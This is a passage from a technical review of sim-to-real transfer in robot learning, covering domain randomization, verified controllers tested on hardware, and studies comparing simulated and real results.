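Once the simulator was accurate, randomization narrowed the sim-to-real gap whether or not the policy received the motor angles. The best results came from policies trained with randomization and given only the body's tilt and rotation speed. They trotted more than three metres without falling in all nine runs. Randomization also lowered the average score across the simulated test conditions, so Tan and colleagues advise using it only when necessary.

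### The same limits in simulation and on the robot

Most hardware studies report how often a policy succeeds, which gives little information about how difficult conditions can get before it fails. Zhaoming Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) measured that limit in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, both in simulation and on a real four-legged robot called Laikago. (Zhaoming Xie is not the Xie who led the work on SIRSA.) They increased one difficulty at a time and recorded the most extreme value at which the robot could stay balanced for more than 10 seconds.

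The researchers tested trotting, in which diagonally opposite legs swing together, and pacing, in which the two legs on the same side swing together. None of the policies had trained with randomization or on slopes. The simulated figures are means and standard deviations over three trained policies per gait. On hardware, the researchers tested only one policy per gait because they were worried about damaging the robot.

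| Limit | Trotting, simulated | Trotting, real | Pacing, simulated | Pacing, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most added mass (kg) | 9 ± 3 | 10 | 20 ± 3 | 8 |
| Longest latency (ms) | 17 ± 1 | 16 | 17 ± 1 | 16 |
| Steepest upward slope (degrees) | 11 ± 1 | 4 | 13 ± 1 | 4 |
| Steepest downward slope (degrees) | 6 ± 0 | 6 | 11 ± 0 | 6 |
| Lowest motor gain (N m per radian) | 27 ± 2 | 27 | 23 ± 1 | 30 |

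Motor gain is how strongly a joint pulls towards its target angle. The policies were trained at a gain of 40, so a policy with a lower limit tolerates a larger drop in gain.

For trotting, the simulator was accurate on everything except upward slopes, where it overstated the limit almost threefold. For pacing, it was accurate only on latency. An engineer who had checked the simulator by loading a trotting robot with weights would have had good reason to trust it, but would have badly misjudged the same robot when pacing.

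All three pacing policies could carry 15 kg in simulation. Nobody used this result to guarantee that the real robot could pace with any load up to 15 kg, but such a guarantee would have failed at little more than half that load.

The difference between 20 and 8 kg is four times the standard deviation of the simulated policies, so an unlucky choice of policy probably doesn't explain it. The way the robot was loaded may explain some of it. In simulation, Xie and colleagues increased the mass of the robot's body, but on the real robot they put a box of bricks on top, which also raises the centre of mass. However, they loaded the trotting robot the same way, and its simulated and real limits agreed.

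Both gaits nevertheless worked on the real robot without randomization. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically accurate to within 5 per cent, and the real latency is usually below 4 milliseconds. The real limits were lower than the simulated ones but still well above errors of that size. A simulator can greatly overestimate a policy's limits and still produce a policy that works in ordinary conditions.

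### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Other researchers had tried and failed to transfer policies directly to the same model of robot for the same kinds of gait. Xie and colleagues copied two of those researchers' design choices to try to find out why the transfer had failed.

One was to withhold the estimate of the body's speed from the policy. The other was to use a much higher motor gain. The torque at a joint is

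torque = gain × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

If a foot hits the ground early and stops the joint 0.1 radians short of its target, the motor pushes against the ground with 4 newton metres at the default gain of 40, and the leg gives way a little. At a gain of 160, it pushes with 16 newton metres, so small errors in footstep timing have much larger effects.

They trained policies for each of these choices, with and without randomization. Randomization varied mass by 20 per cent either way, inertia by 50 per cent, motor gain by 20 newton metres per radian, and latency from 0 to 20 milliseconds. The limits in this table come from simulation, and the last column gives the outcome on the robot.

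| Policy | Added mass (kg) | Latency (ms) | Sideways push (N) | On the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, default design | 20 ± 3 | 17 ± 1 | 43 ± 2 | Worked |
| Pacing, no speed estimate | 18 ± 0 | 12 ± 2 | 22 ± 0 | Failed |
| Pacing, no speed estimate, randomized | 9 ± 4 | 38 ± 2 | 13 ± 5 | Failed |
| Trotting, default design | 9 ± 3 | 17 ± 1 | 50 ± 7 | Worked |
| Trotting, high gain | 18 ± 12 | 17 ± 4 | 18 ± 6 | Failed |
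| Trotting, high gain, randomized | 8 ± 1 | 41 ± 1 | 12 ± 8 | Failed |

Randomization more than doubled the latency the policies could tolerate, but the real robot had little latency. It also at least halved the average mass they could carry, even though mass was one of the randomized parameters. Without a speed estimate, the pacing robot often fell sideways, and adding sideways pushes to its training did not help. With the high gain, the trotting robot moved stiffly and sometimes kicked a foot backwards before it touched the ground.

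Randomization worked well when Xie and colleagues used it to address a single weakness, sensitivity to latency. They trained a policy of the default design with random latencies of up to 20 milliseconds and randomized nothing else. The policy tolerated 32 milliseconds of latency, both in simulation and on the real robot. This is good evidence that a policy on hardware can tolerate conditions well beyond its training range, at least for an effect that the simulator models accurately.

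These results are compatible with the large benefits that Peng and colleagues and Andrychowicz and colleagues found. Laikago's default policies already tolerated much larger errors than the simulator was likely to contain, so randomization could improve them only slightly. By contrast, the simulated arm that pushed the puck was poorly calibrated, and the simulated hand had no tendons or soft surfaces. Whether randomization is necessary depends on how large the simulator's errors are compared with those the policy can already tolerate.

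### Randomization against an adversarial set

Robust reinforcement learning is another way to prepare a policy for a real robot. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) compared it with domain randomization on a physical Unitree A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot.

The policy trains in a single nominal simulator. After each step, the algorithm considers a small set of alternatives to the observed next state and lowers its estimate of future reward to allow for the bad ones. The set is called adversarial because it is wider in the directions where a change would affect the reward most. Nobody has to choose which physical parameters to vary. For comparison, a second policy trained on random masses, motor strengths, joint friction and sensor delays, and a third trained with neither method.

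Each policy ran 50 times on the real robot, for about 30 seconds each time. The reported score is the one that the policy exceeded in 90 per cent of its runs, which is closer to a worst case than the average.

In the easier task, standing up, the unprotected policy failed, while the policy with the adversarial set did about as well as in simulation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the adversarial set can replace randomization for a task this simple. For walking, randomization did better. The unprotected robot hardly moved its legs. The robot with the adversarial set bent and moved all its legs but still did worse than in simulation.

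They attribute the difference to the larger mismatch between simulator and robot in walking, where the estimates of position and speed were noisy and late. The randomized simulators included delays of up to 40 milliseconds, while the nominal simulator had none. This may be why randomization helped more, which would mean that specific knowledge about the robot was more useful than general caution.

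But that knowledge is hard to apply. Zhang and colleagues found that the policy failed to learn even in simulation when they randomized the motor gain over a wide range, and did not transfer to the robot when they used a narrow one.

### How engineers choose the ranges

Engineers still set most ranges by experience and trial and error, according to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, which reviews research up to November 2026. Published studies support this, because they often use the same ranges for different robots. The studies of Minitaur, Laikago and Bolt all varied mass by 20 per cent either way. Zhang and colleagues used the same ranges of motor strength and latency for the A1 that Tan and colleagues had used for Minitaur, which has different motors.

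Friction is a clearer case. Tan and colleagues chose coefficients from 0.5 to 1.25 because that range is typical of Minitaur's rubber feet on carpet. Eight years later, Wei and colleagues used the same range for Solo-8, although that robot had to cross soft ground and pitted grass.

Some engineers now let language models choose the randomization ranges. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes DrEureka, in which a language model sets these ranges and also writes the reward. Its settings matched those designed by people, and it trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball. The survey leaves open whether this approach can extend to choices that affect safety.

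Engineers also combine randomization with methods that reduce the simulator's errors or adapt to them. For the four-legged robot ANYmal, researchers replaced the simulator's motor formula with a neural network. ASAP learns corrections from real runs of the Unitree G1, a humanoid, then continues training in the corrected simulator. The policy for Digit, another humanoid, infers its conditions from recent observations and movements, much as SIRSA does in simulation. Digit has walked outdoors with this policy, which had no outdoor training.

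When a robot combines several of these methods, its success does not show which of them was responsible. The survey concludes that separating their contributions requires matched comparisons. It also graded the main claim of each of 185 papers on all kinds of transfer in robotics, including transfer between tasks and between robots. In 145 of them, the experiment isolated the effect of what was transferred. Only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied, and the survey found no independent replication that met its definition.

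Comparisons that isolate randomization can show modest effects. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) tested whether a policy could control a type of robot hand it had not trained on. With the Shadow hand, the type OpenAI used, randomization raised the success rate from 80.1 to 85.7 per cent. This result measures transfer between hands, not how much randomization narrows the sim-to-real gap.

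Soft materials remain difficult. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes a 2018 experiment in which a robot arm handled cloth after training with randomized images and physics. The arm succeeded in about 90 per cent of trials on the easiest task, but only about 40 per cent when folding the cloth diagonally and 47 per cent when hanging it up. Across several studies of cloth, researchers narrowed the gap between simulation and reality more by changing what they transferred, for example a single flinging motion instead of a complete policy, than by increasing the randomization.

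## Verified controllers tried on hardware

A few research groups have certified a controller against an explicit set of simulated conditions and then run it on hardware, whereas the hardware trials described so far did not test a limit stated in advance. Some neural controllers for a small racing car hit walls even though a proof had ruled out collisions, because the model used in the proof did not include sensor faults. Controllers did better when researchers first measured the simulator's error or added noise to the simulation. However, most of these experiments had too few trials to confirm the low certified failure rates.

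### A proof that left out reflections

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained twelve neural networks to steer an F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car, around a right-angled turn in a hallway. The networks' only input is lidar, which measures distances with lasers. The car runs at constant throttle and reaches about 2.4 metres per second. The researchers wanted to prove that if the car starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of the hallway, it stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds.

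Simulation cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many starting points to try. At each step, a program called Verisig computes a region that contains every state the car could have reached. If none of these regions comes too close to a wall, the property holds for every starting point. Each region is slightly larger than necessary and the excess accumulates, so the researchers cut the strip into slices 0.5 centimetres wide and used thinner slices if the proof failed. For controllers that passed at 0.5 centimetres, verifying each slice took between one and two and a half hours on average.

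Lidar makes the proof much harder. A ray that passes near a corner could hit either of two walls, and the verification program, Verisig, has to follow both possibilities. A typical scan has 1,081 rays, but Verisig could handle only about 40, and the twelve controllers used 21. Verisig proved seven of the controllers safe. It ran out of time on four of the others and crashed on the fifth, so those five may still be safe.

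Ivanov and colleagues then ran every controller in a real hallway with the same dimensions, first ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered, then ten times with them exposed. A lidar ray that hits a shiny surface can bounce away from the sensor, and the car then detects open space where there is a wall. The lidar model did not include this effect.

| Controllers | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces exposed |
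|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| All twelve | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

Although the proof ruled out every crash, five of the seven proven controllers crashed at least once with the surfaces covered, and all seven did with the surfaces exposed. The physical test was also more lenient than the proof, because it counted a run as safe even if the car came within 0.3 metres of a wall, as long as it did not touch it. The car may therefore have broken the certified limit more often than the table shows.

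Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes in the covered hallway to lidar faults that they could not fully eliminate. They conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the real hallway resembles the model. Their data support the weaker conclusion that the model was accurate enough for about 90 per cent of runs to be safe. Controllers with a proof were safe in 91 per cent of runs, about the same as the 90 per cent for controllers without one.

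The training algorithm mattered much more. The researchers trained six controllers with an algorithm called DDPG and six with TD3, a later variant designed to make training more stable. In the covered hallway the two groups did about equally well, with 54 and 55 safe runs out of 60. In the exposed hallway, the DDPG controllers had 22 safe runs and the TD3 controllers had 54. Two of the DDPG controllers had a proof, and together they had 18 safe runs out of 20 in the covered hallway and 2 out of 20 in the exposed one.

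The difficulty of the proof partly predicted this. Both of those DDPG controllers needed slices of 0.2 centimetres to pass, whereas every proven TD3 controller passed at 0.5. A controller that needs thinner slices tends to react more sharply to small changes in its input. But proof difficulty was an unreliable predictor, because two DDPG controllers that failed even at 0.1 centimetres were safe in 8 of 10 exposed runs.

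Once the researchers knew about the reflections, they reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays at random near the corner. Two DDPG controllers were then safe in 24 and 51 per cent of simulated runs, and two TD3 controllers in 75 and 83 per cent. But the researchers could not train a controller that coped reliably with the missing rays.

### Adding the sensor faults to the model

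In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) studied the same car and learned a model of the faults from 115 of the real runs. Their lidar model first computes a perfect scan from the car's position and the shape of the hallway. A neural network then predicts which rays the sensor will lose at that position and sets them to the maximum range.

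They also trained a denoiser, a network that cleans up faulty scans before they reach the controller. They then proved that with this denoiser and one of the TD3 controllers, the car makes the turn safely despite the modelled faults. The proof required 8,236 slices, which took an average of three hours each, or about 2.8 years of processor time in total.

To check the fault model, they simulated four of the original controllers without the denoiser and compared the results with the real runs.

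| Controller | Safe in real runs | Safe in simulation with the fault model |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, first | 80% | 88% |
| TD3, first | 90% | 92% |
| TD3, second | 90% | 98% |
| DDPG, second | 0% | 29% |

The model correctly ranks the worst of the four controllers last, but its predictions are too optimistic for all four. The test was also lenient, because Waite and colleagues had so few recordings that they used all of them for training and kept none for testing. They treat the simulated runs as a partial substitute for test data, since the simulated car strays somewhat from the recorded positions.

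The new proof covers only the faults that the network predicts. On its training data, the network got every ray right in 87 per cent of scans. The car takes 70 scans in a run, at ten a second. If the errors are spread evenly, about nine of those scans contain at least one wrong ray. A hallway with shiny surfaces in other places would require new recordings. Waite and colleagues left a hardware test of the newly verified car to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the larger model would have prevented the crashes.

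### Measuring the gap before certifying

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the simulator's error on two real robots before certifying any controller. One was a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely, and the other was a four-legged robot. They modelled both as a unicycle, a simple vehicle that drives forwards or backwards and turns.

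Their procedure has three steps:

1. Put the robot in a random position, give it a random command, and record how far its next state is from the model's prediction. Repeat this many times and keep the largest error.
2. Build an uncertain simulator that adds a random disturbance, no larger than that error, to every step of the model.
3. Run the controller in randomly generated test scenarios in the uncertain simulator, and accept it if it passes.

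The first and third steps rely on the reasoning behind the zero-failure formula. With 600 measurements on the Robotarium, the largest measured error exceeds at least 99.5 per cent of all errors, with 95 per cent confidence. With 100 measurements on the four-legged robot, it exceeds at least 97 per cent, with the same confidence. In the third step, 300 successful simulated runs certify a success rate of at least 99 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

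The researchers tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot before finding one that passed, which makes it more likely that a poor controller passed by luck. They then ran the chosen controllers in 20,000 simulated scenarios and the certified limits held, so luck is not a serious concern here.

In the hardware trials, each robot had to reach a goal in randomly generated layouts without hitting obstacles. The Robotarium layouts had ten fixed obstacles and three moving robots that the controller did not command. The wheeled robot succeeded in all 40 trials and the four-legged robot in all 10, without tuning on hardware.

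The certificate alone does not guarantee these encouraging results, because the measured error covers only one step. On the four-legged robot, the error may exceed the measured value in up to 3 per cent of steps. A run can last 200 steps, so if large errors occurred independently, more than 99 per cent of runs could include at least one. Even on the Robotarium, 63 per cent of runs could include one. A single large error would not necessarily cause a crash, but the certificate does not cover it.

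The simulated disturbances also take a new random direction at each step, so they partly cancel out, whereas a real robot with one weak motor veers the same way every time. Without correction, 200 random errors add up to about 14 times the size of a typical one, while 200 errors in the same direction add up to 200 times its size. Feedback corrects much of this drift, but the simulated tests do not measure how well.

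The large simulated disturbances probably made up for some of this. The error measured on the Robotarium was 0.198, in a unit that combines metres of position with radians of heading. In one 33-millisecond step, the simulated robot can move at most 7 millimetres and turn about 0.1 radians. The disturbance could therefore be larger than the robot's own movement, and a controller that still reached its goal could tolerate considerable error.

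The same team bounded a whole run instead of a single step in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022). They score each run so that a positive number means success, and search for two quantities: the lowest average score in simulation under any test condition, and the largest average difference between simulated and real scores. Subtracting the second from the first gives a lower bound on the real robot's average score:

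lowest real score ≥ lowest simulated score − largest gap

For example, if the lowest simulated score is 0.30 and the largest gap is 0.12, the real average is at least 0.18 under every test condition. An unmodelled mechanism widens the measured gap, so the bound can account for it without anyone identifying it. However, the bound applies to the average over repeated runs, so an individual run can still fail. The search also depends on an assumption about how smoothly scores vary between test conditions. On a Unitree A1, the gap differed between surroundings, so a gap measured on one surface may not hold on another.

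A single number for the gap is wasteful if the simulator is accurate in some states and poor in others. Control theorists have therefore proposed simulation-gap functions, which bound the error separately for each state x and command u:

size of (real next state − simulated next state) ≤ g(x, u)

An engineer can build such a function from measurements and a limit on how quickly the error changes between them. Suppose the measured error at one position is 3 millimetres, and the error changes by at most 20 millimetres per metre. Then 5 centimetres away it is at most 4 millimetres. A bound built this way covers every state, rather than 97 or 99.5 per cent of them.

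Engineers cannot get the limit on the rate of change from simulation, because it is a property of the real system. The number of measurements also rises steeply with the number of variables. A grid with 20 values for each variable has 8,000 points for three variables and 3.2 million for five. If an engineer takes the measurements from a more detailed simulator instead of the machine, the function bounds only the difference between the two simulators.

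### A cost limit with an allowance for error

SPiDR, the training method that penalizes disagreement between simulators, has a different kind of certificate. It limits a policy's average cost, such as the damage from collisions, so an occasional failure does not violate it. As and colleagues start from a bound that adds γLW/(1 − γ) to the average simulated cost, where L is the most that future cost can change per unit of distance and W is the simulators' average error per step.

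The bound follows from comparing runs that start in the simulator and switch to the real system after different numbers of steps. Switching one step later replaces one real step with a simulated one. This moves the next state by W on average, so it changes the future cost by at most L × W. Going from a fully real run to a fully simulated one takes one such replacement for every step. The discount factors on these changes add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

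Suppose γ is 0.99, the future cost rises by at most 20 for every metre the robot is out of place, and the simulator is wrong by an average of 1 millimetre per step. The real cost can then exceed the simulated cost by at most 99 × 20 × 0.001, or about 2. If the limit on the real cost is 10, the policy's simulated cost has to be below 8.

Plain domain randomization makes no such allowance, and As and colleagues give an example in which it fails however accurate the simulators are. To illustrate with numbers, suppose a robot chooses between two routes, each leading either to a place with a reward and a cost or to a place with neither. The robot may end up in the costly place at most 55 per cent of the time. In every simulator, route A leads there 55 per cent of the time and route B 50 per cent. Domain randomization picks A because it earns the most reward within the limit. If both figures are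 5 points higher in reality, A breaks the limit at 60 per cent, while B would have just met it at 55 per cent.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two machines. A remote-controlled car had to drive to a goal past three obstacles, and its cost rose with the energy of any collision. A four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, had to follow speed commands, and it incurred a cost of 1 for every step in which any joint was more than three quarters of the way to its limit. They ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1.

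SPiDR stayed within the limit on both machines. Plain randomization stayed within it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines. Using a different learning algorithm on the Go1 gave the same result. SPiDR's policies completed every Go1 trial without a fall, while RAMU, a robust method that trained on a single nominal simulator, followed the commands in only 12 per cent of trials.

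As and colleagues tried two simpler remedies, and neither worked. When they trained the car's policy with a stricter limit, even a limit of zero, it still broke the original limit on the real car. In simulation, a policy trained with plain randomization still broke the limit after they widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

However, SPiDR's success did not come entirely from simulation, because As and colleagues chose the weight of its penalty, λ, partly by testing on the real machines. They recommend starting with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. They argue that the first deployment is already safe if the starting value is large enough, but the engineer needs some prior knowledge of the simulator's accuracy to know how large that is.

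### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared omission

SPiDR uses the variance of the simulators' predictions in place of W. This variance may not reflect an effect that all the simulators omit, even when they disagree about something else. Suppose three simulators with different tyre friction predict that a braking car will stop after 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 metres. None of them includes the delay before the brakes act, and the real car stops after 1.30 metres. The penalty would be the same if the real car stopped after 1.05 metres, because the formula uses only the simulated predictions. Adding a hundred more simulators of this kind would improve the estimate of the variation due to friction but would not reveal the delay.

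To prove that the variance is an adequate substitute, As and colleagues assume that the real system's behaviour differs from the average of the simulators by at most a fixed amount, ε. The resulting bound on W is the sum of a multiple of the variance, a multiple of ε, and terms that shrink as the number of simulators grows. ε must account for the braking delay, and its value has to come from knowledge of the real car. They also assume that the variance never falls to zero, and acknowledge that a variance of zero would underestimate the mismatch.

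The penalty can still protect against an effect that the simulators leave out if that effect matters in the states where the simulators disagree. In one simulated test, As and colleagues trained a car's policy on models without tyre forces and tested it on a model that included them. SPiDR was the only one of four methods to meet the limit. In another of their simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart, the simulators generally disagreed more when the command was stronger. If the same is true of the car, the penalty would discourage the hard driving in which tyre forces matter most, but it would not protect against an effect that appears during gentle driving.

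### A steady safety rate and more collisions

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) certified the commands of a navigation policy instead of the robot's whole path. The policy reads lidar distances and the direction of a goal, then commands a speed and a turning rate. A program called POLAR computes guaranteed bounds on both commands when every reading may be wrong by up to 0.01.

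The researchers then simulate the robot's motion for one control interval under nine combinations of commands from within these bounds. They count the state as safe if the robot stays more than 0.4 metres from every obstacle in all nine cases. The safety rate is the share of visited states that pass. The researchers state that only the bounds on the commands are guaranteed, and that the check on the motion is not a formal proof of safety.

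The policy was trained on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and then run 500 times on a Clearpath Jackal, another wheeled robot, in a laboratory with the same layout as the simulation.

| Measure | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate, all runs | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safety rate, runs that ended in a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

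He and colleagues conclude that the policy keeps its verified safety margins in the real world. But the collision rate rose almost fivefold while the safety rate stayed the same, so the safety rate is a poor measure of how often the robot hits things.

Averaging over states explains most of this. Even in the real runs that ended in a collision, 91 per cent of states passed the check, because the robot spent most of the run far from any obstacle. In successful runs, 99.9 per cent passed. If all runs were equally long, doubling the collision rate to 16 per cent would lower the overall safety rate only to about 98.5 per cent. If every run had ended in a collision, the overall rate would still have been 91 per cent.

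The simulated comparisons have the same problem. A policy trained without a safety constraint had a safety rate of 98.4 per cent and collided in 15 per cent of runs. A policy trained with a limit on its average cost had a lower safety rate, 97.4 per cent, but collided in only 4 per cent of runs.

The check also omits some likely causes of the real collisions. He and colleagues attribute the drop in success to the difficulties of physical deployment, including sensor noise and delays before the motors act. The check allows for small sensor errors but assumes that the robot carries out each command immediately and exactly. The robot could therefore hit an obstacle even if the bounds on its commands were correct in every state.

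### Certificates with and without noise

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, compared a mathematical certificate with a statistical one on the same two machines, a cart that balances a pole and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). The mathematical certificate proves that a linear controller returns the system to balance from any starting state in a certain region, if the system is exactly linear and nothing disturbs it.

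The statistical certificate for a neural policy gives 99 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of simulated runs from the region break a safety limit or fall below a guaranteed score. It requires about 460 runs without a failure. If a run fails, the method adds it to the training scenarios, trains the policy further and restarts the test. Once the policy passes, the method enlarges the region in one direction and repeats the process.

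Repeated tests need the same correction as tests of several policies. To keep 99 per cent confidence across all 20 tests, each test would require about 760 clean runs instead of 460.

The final regions were 6 times as large as the linear controller's for the cart and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. Because the cart's state has four variables and the quadrotor's has twelve, both regions grew by an average of about 57 per cent in each direction.

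Curcio and colleagues trained one version of the neural policy without noise and another with small random errors in its observations and commands. On the real cart, they started each controller 10, 20 and 28 centimetres from the target. From 10 centimetres, the policy trained with noise settled in 1.2 seconds, the one trained without noise in 15 seconds and the linear controller in 19 seconds. The results were more mixed with a powerful fan blowing. From 28 centimetres, the linear controller settled in 2.4 seconds, while the policy trained without noise took the full 20 seconds of the run.

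The quadrotor had to fly through a series of points in a cage. The researchers first tested three controllers, one linear and two neural, in a detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer, where they performed about equally well. On the real drone, however, the linear controller was slower, and it failed with the fan on. Both neural policies finished the course, and the one trained with noise followed it most accurately. The proof for the linear controller was still correct, but neither the fan nor the drone's real dynamics met its assumptions.

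Curcio and colleagues also tested policies from the first stage of training. In simulation, these had passed the statistical test for at most 1 per cent failures on the original, smaller region. On the real cart, the policy trained without noise could not keep the system stable, so its certificate from a noise-free simulation gave no protection. The policy trained with noise completed the task, though less steadily than its final version.

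The final policy trained without noise worked on the real cart, so noise was not the only factor that helped. Curcio and colleagues suggest using the size of the certified region to judge whether a policy is ready for hardware. This is plausible, since a policy that can recover from a wider range of states is more likely to recover from an unexpected disturbance. But the final policies had also trained for longer, so the comparison does not separate the effect of a larger region from that of more training. It also covers only two machines.

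### How much the trials can confirm

The table lists the certified controllers that researchers ran on hardware. For the racing car, it includes only the seven controllers with a proof.

| Machine | Certified property | Assumed set | Physical trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, reflective surfaces covered | Never within 0.3 m of a wall for 7 seconds | All starts in a 20 cm strip, with fault-free lidar | 70 | 6 crashes |
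| Racing car, reflective surfaces exposed | Same | Same | 70 | 23 crashes |
| Robotarium robot | Success in at least 99% of simulated runs | Unicycle model plus measured one-step error | 40 | No failures |
| Four-legged robot | Same | Same | 10 | No failures |
| Remote-controlled car (SPiDR) | Average collision cost within a limit | Random simulators, with a bounded mismatch | 5 per policy | Limit met |
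| Unitree Go1 (SPiDR) | Average joint-limit cost within a limit | Same | 10 per policy | Limit met, no falls |
| Clearpath Jackal | Bounds on speed and turn commands | Observation errors up to 0.01 | 500 | 8% collisions |
| Cart and pole, final neural policies | At most 1% violations in simulated runs | Starts in an enlarged region, with or without noise | Three starting positions, with and without a fan | Pole balanced |
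| Quadrotor, final neural policies | Same | Same | A course of points, with and without a fan | Course completed |
| Quadrotor, linear controller | Return to balance from a region of starts | Linear model, no disturbance | Same | Failed with the fan |

Neither controller failed on hardware, but there were too few trials to confirm the failure rate certified in simulation. Both were certified to fail at most 1 per cent of the time, and confirming that on hardware at 95 per cent confidence would take 299 trials without a failure. After ten trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the same confidence. A robot that failed once in every 15 runs, for example, would complete ten in a row about half the time. After the Robotarium's 40 trials, the rate could still be as high as 7 per cent.

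Averages have a similar problem when they depend mainly on rare events. If a car had a 1 in 20 chance of a violent collision on each run, five runs would include no collision 77 per cent of the time, and the measured average damage could then be well below the true average.

A single crash was enough to show that the racing car's guarantee did not hold in the real hallway, and Ivanov and colleagues recorded 29 crashes by controllers that had been proven safe.

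Trial conditions matter as much as the number of trials. Most of these trials took place in surroundings that resembled the simulation, such as a hallway with the same dimensions or a laboratory with the same layout. The reflective surfaces and the fan departed most clearly from the assumed conditions. The seven verified racing controllers crashed almost four times as often with the reflective surfaces exposed, and the quadrotor's linear controller failed only with the fan on.

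## Surveys and paired comparisons of simulated and real results

A single hardware study rarely has enough trials to confirm a low failure rate. Published studies taken together probably can't show how often simulated results carry over to real robots either, because researchers choose which policies to test and which results to report. A survey of 185 papers gives no such rate. Studies that run the same policies in simulation and on real robots show that some simulators rank policies well and predict their average success, but can still miss safety failures. In one comparison, three robot-arm policies broke no safety rules in 90 simulated runs but broke a rule in 53 of 90 real runs.

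### Why the survey gives no transfer rate

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, by Yuanzhi He and Jiayu Xu, grades 185 papers on how well each tested its main claim. Demonstrations without a comparison got the lowest grade. Papers got middling grades if their comparisons mixed the effect of the transfer with that of something else, such as a larger model or more data. To reach the second-highest grade, a paper had to compare conditions that differed only in what the researchers transferred. For the highest grade, it also had to report the number of trials and the spread of the results.

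The top two grades went to 145 papers (78.4 per cent), including 15 (8.1 per cent) that received the highest grade. Of the 43 claims about moving from simulation to reality, 34 isolated what was transferred, and three of those also reported the spread.

The 78.4 per cent is the share of papers with a controlled comparison. It isn't a success rate, because a careful experiment in which the policy failed on the robot would count towards it. The grades also don't measure the size of the effect or the realism of the test. He and Xu point out that a physical experiment with the second-highest grade can be more useful for deployment than a simulated experiment with the highest grade.

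They also say the figures do not describe the whole field. They found papers through keyword searches and citations, favoured work on how transfer happens, and stopped when further searching turned up no new mechanisms. They did not record how many papers the searches returned, so nobody can calculate what share of the field they sampled. One person did most of the grading, and the graded papers run only to July 2026.

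The survey found no independent replication, which it defined as a group sharing no authors with the original study repeating the same comparison under closely matching conditions. Trying the idea on a new robot or task did not count. He and Xu add that replications may exist outside their collection.

### A simulator flaw that policies exploited

More direct evidence comes from running the same policies in a real place and in a simulated copy of it. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) did this with a small wheeled robot in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a laboratory and scanned each layout in 3D. They then ran each of nine navigation policies 45 times in the laboratory and 45 times in simulation, for a total of 810 runs.

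They summarized the results with what they called the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient. If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies, then

SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[ Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² ]

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and close to 0 if they have no linear relationship.

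With the settings of a 2019 navigation contest, the coefficient for success was 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. For a score that also rewards short routes, the coefficient was 0.60, and simulation ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

Part of the cause was how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the policies had learned to use this to cut corners, sometimes on paths that seemed to pass through walls. The real robot stopped on contact. Training rewards whatever scores well in the simulator, so it can lead a policy towards situations where the simulator is wrong.

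Kadian and colleagues then ran the simulator with sliding on or off and with 11 levels of motor noise. It matched the real results best with sliding off and no noise. The coefficient rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, but 5 pairs of policies were still in the wrong order. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in the route score fell from 0.14 to 0.05, although one policy was still off by 0.16.

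Turning off sliding corrected a real mistake, so some of this improvement would probably carry over to other policies and rooms. But Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same real runs that they used to measure the improvement, so 0.844 is optimistic. The choice of zero noise is a warning sign, since real motors are noisy. They suggest that their noise model may not have matched the robot.

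### Similar averages, different failures

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of controlling a robot as it searched six unfamiliar homes for objects such as a chair or a toilet. The end-to-end policy is one neural network that turns camera images into movements. The modular policy marks detected objects on a map, uses a trained network to choose where to explore, and uses a conventional planner to move the robot. The classical policy is the same as the modular one, except that it always explores the nearest unexplored area.

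| Policy | Simulated benchmark | One real home (10 runs) | Six real homes (60 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 90% | 80% |
| End-to-end, version 1 | 77% | 0% | Not run |
| End-to-end, version 2 | 71% | 0% | Not run |
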